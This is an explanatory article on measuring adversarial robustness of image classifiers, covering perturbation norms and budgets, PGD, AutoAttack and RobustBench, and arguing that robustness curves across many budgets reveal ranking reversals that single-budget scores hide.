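# Measuring adversarial robustness across a range of perturbation strengths

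## Adversarial perturbations, budgets and robust accuracy

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research concerns image classifiers, because small changes to a photograph, often invisible to a person, can make a neural network assign it to the wrong class. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image by up to a fixed amount. Researchers mostly measure it on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Older experiments often use MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits.

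A classifier receives an image x as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs one number per class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the prediction unchanged but pushes the first probability to almost exactly 1. A model can therefore look far more certain while making the same predictions, and some attacks fail for this reason.

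An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x that makes the model misclassify x + δ, even though the correct label y is the same for both images. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) makes explicit that the unchanged label is an assumption. No one relabels each altered image by hand, so the assumption rests on δ being small.

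### How large a change is

"Small" needs a unit, and the field uses four, all of them norms of the vector δ:

- ℓ0 counts how many numbers in the image changed.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number.

If an attacker changes one number by 0.03, another by −0.04 and leaves the rest alone, the perturbation has size 2 in ℓ0, 0.07 in ℓ1, 0.05 in ℓ2 and 0.04 in ℓ∞.

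The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The most common value is 8/255 in ℓ∞. Each pixel of a digital colour image has red, green and blue channels, each with a whole-number level from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts these levels on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower each channel of each pixel by up to eight levels. For example, a red level of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once.

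A budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. Changing all 3,072 values by eight levels, the ℓ∞ limit, gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that ℓ2 budget could change one channel of one pixel by half its range, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget.

With the norm and ε fixed, and F(x) standing for the predicted class, robust accuracy over N test images is

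RA(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ F(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and xᵢ + δ must remain a valid image. At ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy on unaltered images, known as clean accuracy. An image that the model gets wrong from the start counts as lost at every budget.

Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because the model must be correct for every δ. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that checking all allowed changes is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules out an exact answer for large models. Evaluators instead run attacks and report as robust accuracy the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under every attack they tried.

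### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) centred both their evaluation and their defence on it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD is a fixed-budget attack, which means it looks for the most damaging change within a given ε. It needs a loss L that grows as the model gets worse at classifying the image. This is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. In ℓ∞, PGD runs as follows.

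1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
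5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then check whether the model now misclassifies the image.

In a formula, with Π for the projection,

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x(t), y)) ]

With the same red value of 120, ε at eight levels and α at two, the random start might put the value at 123. If each gradient step increases it, it goes to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is a one-step version with α = ε and no random start.

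When an attack succeeds, it produces an image that anyone can feed to the model to confirm the error. A failed attack doesn't prove that no such image exists, because PGD follows one path through a space of thousands of dimensions and a damaging change may lie elsewhere. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the exact value, and a better attack can only lower that bound. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 and found 56.1% robust accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. The model and perturbation budget stayed the same, while the attack effort, meaning the computation an attack spends on steps, restarts or queries to the model, increased.

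They had some evidence that PGD came close to the worst case. They restarted it from 100,000 random points on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not find much better solutions. However, PGD does fail on some networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When the probability of the true class is nearly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is nearly zero, and a computer's limited precision can round it to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

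The choice of attack can greatly change a model's measured robust accuracy. A CIFAR-10 model published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019 had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An improved form of PGD that still used the cross-entropy loss lowered this only to 79.67%, which would make the model look almost immune, but a more varied set of attacks with the same perturbation budget lowered it to 40.22%. The scale of the logits caused the difference. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's decisions, ordinary PGD became far more effective.

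Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for individual images, that no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. For most models this bound is far too low to be informative, particularly if they were not trained for certification. An exception is an MNIST model that was trained for certification and has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞. The strongest attacks of Croce and Hein reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its exact robust accuracy lies between these two figures.

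### Adversarial training

The defence behind most robust models is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part attacks the current network, and the outer part adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the perturbed images the attack finds. For CIFAR-10, they ran PGD on every training image, with seven steps of two levels each and a budget of eight levels. The attack used in training has to be strong. Networks trained on images with large one-step FGSM perturbations learned to handle those images but had no resistance to PGD.

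Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. The wide network in these experiments could reach 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, but scored 87.3% after adversarial training. The method also requires choosing ε before training begins, so the budget affects the model as well as the test.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

By 2020 stronger attacks had broken many published defences, and researchers were tuning the attacks they used to test their own models. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which needs no such tuning, as a minimum test for any new defence. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

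1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD begins with steps of 2ε and halves them at set checkpoints if too few recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point so far.
2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. It too aims at nine wrong classes.
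4. Square Attack, a black-box method. It sees only the model's output scores and tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image.

The first three are white-box attacks, with full access to the network and its gradients. The second attack uses a loss that avoids the scaling problem. In its basic form, the loss takes the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and reverses the sign. For logits of 4, 2 and 1 with the first class correct, the loss is −(4 − 2)/(4 − 1), or about −0.67. Logits of 40, 20 and 10 give the same loss, so inflating the logits no longer affects it.

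Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. A model from Mądry's group fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. Another defence fell from 66.9%, far above Mądry's model, to 26.93%, far below it. For the one exception, the original figure was 0.03 points lower, but obtaining it had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

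AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that its output doesn't indicate how far that bound is above the worst case. AutoAttack also tends to stop early. In *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran two of its component attacks past their default limits and found that many runs were still improving at those limits.

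RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues excluded three types of model that make standard attacks fail without being more robust: models with zero gradients, models with random components, and models that solve an optimization problem for each input. The leaderboard fixes one budget per norm and dataset: 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. The submitted models trained against the same budgets. RobustBench also accepts outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, and lists the lowest figure anyone has found as the "best known" robust accuracy.

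The second-placed CIFAR-10 model in ℓ∞ shows why that column exists. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to the top model and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an adapted attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. The top model, from a 2024 paper on scaling laws for robustness, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68% on RobustBench in April 2026. Its developers trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-100 at the same budget was 42.66%.

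Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably since Mądry's model scored 44.04%, but most of the gain came early, with the leading entry already at 66.56% in 2021. Changes of at most eight levels still cause the top model to misclassify about 20 of every 100 images that it classified correctly without them. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models give up, counted 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ ranking and 20 in the ℓ2 ranking, none newer than 2024.

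### Where the reference budgets came from

The reference budgets are older than the leaderboard. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of eight levels. They said the set of allowed changes should capture "perceptual similarity between images", but didn't explain why they chose eight rather than six or twelve. By early 2020, the models Croce and Hein collected already came with budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 4/255. Croce and colleagues then adopted thresholds "established in the literature", adding that these are chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every image within the budget.

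That condition rules out very large budgets, because an attacker with more than 0.5 in ℓ∞ can turn any picture into a uniform grey that no classifier could recognize. It is much less useful for choosing among smaller budgets. If a cat is still recognizable after a change of eight levels, it is also recognizable after two or four, and the condition doesn't explain why ImageNet gets half the budget of CIFAR-10. Liang and colleagues make the same objection. They found no rigorous justification in earlier work and suspect that the choices are "purely empirical". Risse and colleagues also knew of no stated reasons. They trace the form of the CIFAR-10 values to the 8-bit colour channels, but not the choice of eight.

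Using a conventional budget makes results comparable across papers, but it does not make that budget correct. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) treats ε as a parameter with no technically right or wrong value. In training, ε sets the strongest attacker the model should resist, and a larger value generally reduces accuracy on unaltered images. How much accuracy to give up for protection against stronger attackers depends on what the model is for.

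## Why a score at one budget can mislead

If a model has a robust accuracy of 50% at 8/255, its accuracy at 4/255 can lie anywhere between 50% and its clean accuracy, and at 12/255 anywhere between 50% and zero. The robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget, fills in these values. Critics of single-budget scores object mainly to their use in ranking models, and their argument runs as follows:

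1. The robustness curves of real models cross, so a model can be ahead at some budgets and behind at others.
2. Nothing in the task of classifying images determines which budget to test.
3. Many published comparisons nevertheless use only one.
4. A ranking from such a comparison may therefore fail at another budget.

If the robustness curves cross, that alone is enough for a score at one budget to mislead. Testing only at the correct budget can't solve this, because there is no correct budget. The problem is common because evaluations habitually use one budget.

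### How two curves can cross

Risse and colleagues illustrate a crossing with a small set of points in a plane and two classifiers, one with a smooth boundary between the classes and one with a squiggly boundary. Both classify every point correctly. Half of the points lie within ε of the smooth boundary and the other half lie more than 2ε from it, while every point lies between ε and 2ε from the squiggly boundary. Their robust accuracies are:

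| Budget | Smooth boundary | Squiggly boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| ε | 50% | 100% |
| 2ε | 50% | 0% |

The squiggly classifier looks perfect at ε but gets nothing right at 2ε. Someone who can choose the budget can make either classifier look much better than the other.

Risse and colleagues also prove a general result. For any two finite sets of budgets with no member in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. The proof places the data on a line. For the sets {1, 3} and {2, 4}, seven points are enough:

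- Classifier A has its boundary at −4 and classifier B has its boundary at +4.
- Four points of one class lie to the left of −4, two of them 1.5 from A's boundary and two 3.5 from it.
- Three points of the other class lie to the right of +4, one of them 0.5 from B's boundary and two 2.5 from it.

Both classifiers get all seven points right. The points on the left are more than 8 away from B's boundary, so at these budgets an attacker can make only A misclassify them. Similarly, an attacker can make only B misclassify the points on the right. At a budget of 1, A still gets seven points right and B gets six. At 2, A gets five and B gets six. At 3, A gets five and B gets four, and at 4, A gets three and B gets four. The lead changes three times, and more points would allow more changes.

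The theorem shows what is possible on specially constructed data, but it doesn't establish how often trained networks behave this way. Robust accuracy never rises as the budget grows, so testing both models at two budgets can sometimes rule out a crossing anywhere between those budgets. If model A scores higher at 8/255 than model B does at 4/255, then A leads at every budget in between, because A cannot drop below its score at 8/255 and B cannot exceed its score at 4/255.

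Whether two curves cross also depends on the norm. A linear classifier predicts from the sign of wᵀx + b, and the distance from an input x to its boundary in the ℓp norm is

d(x) = |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 multiplies all of a linear classifier's distances by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This factor is 1 for a classifier that uses a single input value and √n for one that weights n values equally. If two classifiers have different factors, the switch stretches their curves by different amounts, so curves that don't cross in one norm may cross in the other. Risse and colleagues give a pair of linear classifiers whose curves cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

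### Crossings between trained networks

Risse and colleagues then measured five published CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞. One had ordinary training and one had adversarial training. A third minimized a provable upper bound on its worst-case loss. The last two used margin regularization, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images: one combined it with adversarial training, and the other applied it in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at once. Converted from error rates, their robust accuracies were:

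| Budget | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Provable loss bound | Margin + adversarial training | Margin in two norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four robust methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. It is last by only one percentage point, but it goes from five points ahead of the provable bound at 1/255 to 19 points behind it at 8/255. Other pairs keep their order. The model with the provable bound scores 27% at 8/255, which is more than the two-norm margin model scores at 4/255, so it leads that model at every budget from 4/255 to 8/255.

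These are early results on small networks with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Risse and colleagues attacked them with PGD at a software library's standard settings, not with AutoAttack. The model that combined margins with adversarial training was trained at 2/255, so the budget in the last row is four times its training budget.

The accuracy curves of larger networks also cross as the perturbation budget grows. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, compared 16 models, including an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and one trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against the stability of predictions under attack. On unaltered images, the adversarially trained network is more accurate, with 87.3% to TRADES's 84.9%. At a budget of 8/255, under an attack much like PGD without the random start,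 TRADES is ahead with 56.8% to 48.3%. It is still ahead at a budget of 0.05 but behind at 0.15.

The two curves therefore cross at least twice. The later crossing, between 13 and 38 levels, doesn't matter for changes of up to eight levels, but the earlier one lies inside the usual range. Liang and colleagues suggest interpreting the well-known trade-off between clean and robust accuracy the same way, with different models being most robust at different budgets. Papers that report both clean and robust accuracy already give two points on each model's curve, and the models often rank differently at those points.

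Scionis and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models by running AutoAttack at ten budgets. Across the budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five ranks in ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two in ℓ∞.

Scionis and colleagues plot two pairs of models whose order flips above the leaderboard's reference budget, despite a large gap at that budget. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a model that Wang and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks scores 71.1% at the reference budget of 0.5. A model that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together scores 58.9% there but does better than Wang's at larger budgets. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, one model leads another by 53.9% to 45.2% at 4/255 but falls behind at larger budgets.

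The ImageNet pair is the only ℓ∞ crossing observed in the study above the reference budget. Most of the rank changes in ℓ∞ presumably come from smaller budgets, where the ranking approaches the ranking by clean accuracy, or from models whose scores are too close to show a clear crossing. Other pairs never cross. For example, in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the best model in the study scores higher than Maini's at every budget.

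Counting ranks also hides how small the differences in score can be. Each score comes from 1,000 images, so one image changes it by 0.1 points. In ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the top two models at the reference budget are one image apart, and the top four are within 2.6 points. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the models in ninth to thirteenth place are within 1.6 points of each other. A single score in that range has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, though the error in the difference between two models tested on the same images is smaller.

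At large budgets, every model's accuracy approaches zero, so the ranking depends on a handful of images. Half of the ImageNet models are already below 7% at the ℓ2 reference budget, including two at 2.6% and 2.2%.

The choice of attack can also change how models rank. When Scionis and colleagues replaced AutoAttack with their own set of attacks at the same ℓ2 budget, one CIFAR-10 model rose from sixth place to fourth. Its score hardly changed, but the new attacks lowered the scores of two other models by 0.8 points each. So two models' measured curves may cross because an attack works less well on one of them at some budgets, even if the exact curves don't cross.

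The ℓ2 ranking also covers an unusually mixed set of models, since only five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained against ℓ2 attacks. Models built for different norms are more likely to have differently shaped curves than models built for the same norm. The large reversals are good evidence that the choice of budget can decide which of two real models scores higher, but the rank counts are much weaker evidence that this choice often makes a difference that matters.

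### How far the task determines the budget

The task does not seem to determine the budget, since researchers working on the same images used considerably different values before the leaderboard. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) trained and tested CIFAR-10 models at 4/255 in ℓ∞, half the value now in common use, and at 0.314 in ℓ2. The models that Dong and colleagues collected include a certified CIFAR-10 defence designed for 2/255 and three ImageNet defences designed for 16/255, which is four times the leaderboard's current ImageNet budget.

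The distance between images limits the budget at which a classifier can be fully robust. Risse and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 images from different classes are 0.27 apart in ℓ∞. The image halfway between them is within 0.135 of both, so no classifier can classify both robustly at a budget of 0.135 or more. This limit is over four times 8/255, and it doesn't rule out robustness at any smaller budget.

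The ceiling differs greatly between datasets. In a set of German traffic signs, the closest pair is only 0.07 apart, so the ceiling is half that, 0.035. A budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), which is well below the ceiling on CIFAR-10, would almost reach it on the traffic signs.

### How common single-budget comparisons are

Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for a single budget, five for a few budgets, and only five for a broad range. Three of those last five concerned randomized smoothing, a certification method that produces a radius for each image and so gives a whole curve across budgets without extra work. The sample is small and more than six years old.

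They attributed the habit to a lack of awareness, but that can't be the whole explanation, because published papers had already recommended an alternative. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommended plotting accuracy against the budget and called the plot one of the most useful diagnostics. Dong and colleagues made the same recommendation that year. RobustBench nevertheless adopted fixed budgets the following year.

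Some studies still use a single budget. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), a study of the internal representations of neural networks, used its software's default budget of 8/255 for all four of its attacks. It lists the use of one budget as a limitation and describes a test at several budgets as the most informative check it left out.

### Training to a single threshold

A fixed test budget also affects how developers build models, because they tend to train at the budget that will be used for testing. Training at 0.1 encourages a model to place its decision boundary just over 0.1 from each training image, with much less incentive to move it further. Suppose two models both score 80% at 0.1. In the first, the images still classified correctly under attack are spread between 0.1 and 0.3 from the boundary, while in the second they are all just beyond 0.1. Testing at 0.12 would lower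 the first model's score only slightly but reduce the second's to nearly zero.

Risse and colleagues found a possible case of this in two models trained at 0.1, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Both robustness curves change slope at about 0.1. The researchers call this a potential sign of overfitting to the threshold. They are right to be cautious, because we would also expect a bend near the training budget if training simply worked up to that point and no further. Plotting the curve at least makes the bend visible, which a score at a single budget can't do.

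Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, provides numbers for a much larger drop. He trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST in three ways and attacked each version with 20-step PGD and three restarts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

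The network trained at 0.1 loses 13 points as the budget rises from zero to 0.1, and another 65 points as it rises from 0.1 to 0.2. In a test at 0.1 alone, the two adversarially trained networks would score within about two points of each other, although one of them almost completely fails at 0.2.

Durgule's results support only part of his conclusion that robustness does not transfer across budgets. Robustness does not transfer from the smaller budget to the larger one, but the network trained at 0.2 is also robust at 0.1, where it does slightly better than the network trained at 0.1. The experiment covers one small network and one dataset, so the size of the drop may differ for larger models.

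Training every model at the largest budget of interest does not always work, though those figures might suggest it. If it did, the resulting model would lead at nearly every budget, and one test at the top of the range would settle most comparisons. *CAT* (2020), which proposes choosing a separate training budget for each image, explains the appeal of training at the largest budget. A network with no errors at a large budget would also have none at a smaller one, because every change within the smaller budget is also within the larger one. Real networks do make errors, and for them a large training budget has a drawback.

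Training can fail at large budgets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found that standard adversarial training no longer reduced the loss on attacked training images at budgets above about 0.35 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, although an extended procedure worked at larger budgets. Even when training succeeds, the network may generalize less well. In *CAT*'s experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained at a large budget made almost no errors on training images attacked at any smaller budget, but it had a larger gap between training and test performance than networks trained at smaller budgets.

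*Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) trained a series of networks at budgets of up to 12 levels and attacked all of them with PGD at four strengths. For each strength, the network with the fewest errors had been trained at a somewhat larger budget than the attack used. The network trained at 12 levels made up to 8% more errors than the best one. The best training budget thus depends on the test budget, so fixing the test budget in a benchmark also determines which way of training looks best.

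### The case for a fixed budget

Testing at one budget makes sense when the threat model sets that budget. Security researchers evaluate a defence against a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, including the budget. If an attacker can change each value by at most eight levels, the defender needs to know robust accuracy at 8/255. How the model behaves at 20 levels is irrelevant, and an average over many budgets would include attackers that the threat model excludes. Robust accuracy at any smaller budget is at least as high as at 8/255, because every change allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at 8/255.

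This argument is sound when there is a reason for the chosen limit, but the limits in the usual benchmarks are set by convention. The guarantee for weaker attackers also gives only a minimum accuracy for each model, so it doesn't show which of two models is more robust to them. In the example with the smooth and squiggly boundaries, the classifier that wins at 2ε still classifies at least half of its points correctly at ε, as guaranteed, but the other classifier does better at ε.

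Using a single budget also makes models easier to compare, and it partly answers Risse and colleagues' concern that anyone free to choose the budget can choose the winner. If a leaderboard sets one budget for everyone, authors can't search for a value that flatters their model. With a curve, authors regain some of that freedom because they can draw attention to the part where their own model leads.

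However, everybody can train for a budget they know in advance. Publishing a curve over an agreed set of budgets would prevent selective reporting equally well. The curve would include the conventional score, so older results would remain comparable.

Testing at a single budget also takes less computation. In the tests of Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack needed up to 7,566 queries (forward or backward passes through the network) per image at one budget. The most robust models require the most queries, because AutoAttack continues only with images on which its attacks have failed so far. Repeating the test at ten budgets would multiply much of that computation. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that computing curves for the best models on large datasets is very computationally demanding.

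Minimum-norm attacks reduce the computation needed, since one run gives a distance for each image and the distances give the whole curve. The largest set of attacks that Scionis and colleagues assembled produces a curve with 12,000 queries per image, less than twice the most that AutoAttack uses at a single budget. The set is slightly weaker than AutoAttack at the conventional ℓ∞ budgets. On the 13 models held out for testing, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.2 points lower on average, and so closer to the worst case. An evaluator who needs the tightest possible figure at one budget therefore still has a reason to use all the computation there.

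Some findings also hold when the budget changes, and testing at a second budget can be enough to show this. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) studied patterns in medical images that help a classifier but that small perturbations can disrupt. Its main experiments used a budget of 4/255, and it repeated them at 8/255. Accuracies shifted, in some datasets considerably, but classifiers trained only on these patterns still performed well above chance, and robust models still lost some accuracy on clean images. These are broad effects, though, and rankings of closely matched models are more sensitive because a shift of one or two points can reverse them.

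## The robustness curve and how it is measured

Every input has a minimal adversarial distance d, the size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it. If the model already gets the input wrong, d is zero. The robustness curve gives, for each perturbation budget ε, the share of test inputs whose distance is greater than ε:

ρ(ε) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ d(xᵢ) > ε ]

Suppose a model's distances on ten images, in levels out of 255, are 0, 0, 1, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12. The curve starts at 80%, because the model gets two images wrong without any attack. It falls to 70% at a budget of 1, to 50% at 3, to 20% at 8 and to zero at 12. An image with a distance of exactly 8 counts as lost at a budget of 8, since the budget allows a change of that size.

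The curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises, because increasing ε can only remove images from the count. The share of images with d ≤ ε is the distribution function F(ε) of the minimal distances, so ρ(ε) = 1 − F(ε). The curve therefore contains the same information as a sorted list of distances. It reaches 50% at the median distance and is steep where many images have similar distances. For example, most distances for Durgule's network trained at 0.1 were between 0.1 and 0.2.

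The sorted list leaves out which distance belongs to which image. Two models with identical curves may fail on quite different images.

### From spam filters to image classifiers

The curve is older than most research on attacks against neural networks. Biggio, Fumera and Roli used it to test spam filters in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014). Their attacker could disguise words typical of spam or add words typical of legitimate email, up to a maximum number of words per message, which is a perturbation budget in ℓ0.

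Eight spam filters were trained on 10,000 emails and tested on the next 10,000. The filters used two learning methods and vocabularies of 1,000 to 20,000 words. The score measured how much spam a filter caught, averaged over settings that wrongly blocked at most 10% of legitimate email. With no words changed, this was the ordinary test score, and all eight filters performed very similarly. Scores fell as the attacker changed more words, reaching zero after 30 to 50 changes, depending on the filter.

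These curves were exact, which is rarely possible for neural networks. Each filter added up one weight per word, so the attacker's best strategy was to go through the words from the largest weight to the smallest, making every change that lowered the total until the allowance ran out.

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first decade, calls such a plot a security evaluation curve. The horizontal axis can show any measure of attack strength, including the number of malicious examples an attacker adds to the training data. One of the review's examples is a robot's vision system that recognizes 28 kinds of object, with a defence that rejects images unlike the training data. The defence helped against small perturbations but caused some extra errors on unaltered images. At larger budgets, the network's internal features for the altered images became indistinguishable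 from those of the attacker's target class, so the defence stopped working, which a test at one small budget would not have shown.

The name "robustness curve" comes from *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019), which plots error rate instead of accuracy, so its curve rises from the clean error. The paper also defines a margin curve, which plots the share of images whose prediction can be changed by a perturbation within the budget, whether or not the original prediction was right. The margin curve always starts at zero and separates stability from accuracy, but a classifier that gives the same answer for every image has a perfect margin curve.

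Göpfert and colleagues also showed how much the curve can depend on the norm. Changing the norm only stretches a linear classifier's curve, but it can also change the curve's shape when the decision boundary is curved. They placed points at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from a parabola, so the ℓ2 error jumps from zero to one at a single budget. The same points lie at varying ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from the parabola, so the error rises in several steps under those norms.

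At the same numerical ε, an ℓ∞ attacker can make every change available to an ℓ2 attacker, so the ℓ∞ curve is never above the ℓ2 curve. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.74 can make every change available to an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞ must therefore lie between the values of the ℓ2 curve at 1.74 and at 0.031 (8/255). For most models, these bounds are too far apart to replace a separate ℓ∞ measurement.

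In the same year, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommended plotting accuracy against the budget and extending the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches zero. Many published plots stop soon after the conventional budget, so they omit the part of the curve most useful for checking the attack.

### Two ways to measure the curve

An evaluator can repeat a fixed-budget attack such as PGD at several budgets and join the results into a curve. Between two neighbouring budgets, the true curve may lie anywhere between the two measured values. Scionis and colleagues traced AutoAttack's curve this way. They ran it at nine budgets spread over the distances their own attacks had found, and at the leaderboard's reference budget, then drew straight lines between the ten points.

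Running a separate search for each image gives more detail. If the attack succeeds on an image at 16 levels, the evaluator tries 8, and if the attack fails at 8, tries 12. Over a range of 32 levels, this binary search finds the smallest perturbation at which the attack succeeds, to within one level, in five runs instead of 32.

A minimum-norm attack needs only one run per image. The evaluator sorts the resulting distances and counts how many exceed each value of ε, as *HO-FMN* (2024) describes for one such attack. The evaluator can later add another value of ε to the plot without rerunning the attack.

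Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, divide the gradient-based versions into three groups:

- Soft-constraint attacks minimize a weighted combination of the perturbation's size and the model's preference for the true class. They have to find a suitable weight for each image, which takes many steps.
- Boundary attacks move along the decision boundary towards the point closest to the original image. They need fewer steps, but each step involves a relatively expensive optimization problem.
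- Projected-gradient attacks run something like PGD inside a limit that they keep adjusting. Pintor and colleagues' own attack, FMN, belongs here.

Biggio and Roli object to testing security with minimal perturbations. They argue that a real attacker would use the whole allowed perturbation to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong class. An example that only just crosses the decision boundary may also stop working if the deployed system differs slightly from the tested one. However, a perfect minimal-perturbation attack and a perfect maximum-confidence attack give the same robustness curve, because some change within ε causes an error exactly when the smallest change that causes an error is no larger than ε. The objection matters more for measures that also count the model's confidence.

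### A minimum-norm attack step by step

Scionis and colleagues turned Auto-PGD, the main component of AutoAttack, into a minimum-norm attack called APGDmin. APGDmin moves through the space of images the way Auto-PGD does, but replaces the fixed budget with a radius that changes during the run, following FMN's rules.

1. Estimate how far away the boundary is. The estimate treats the network as linear near the image and divides the margin, here the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, by the size of the margin's gradient in the dual norm. This is the distance formula for a linear classifier. The result becomes the first radius.
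2. Take a gradient step towards misclassification and pull the perturbation back inside the radius.
3. If the model now misclassifies the image, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the radius.
4. If the model is still correct, expand the radius.
5. Repeat from step 2 with smaller and smaller adjustments to the radius. At set checkpoints, halve the step size and restart from the best adversarial example found so far.

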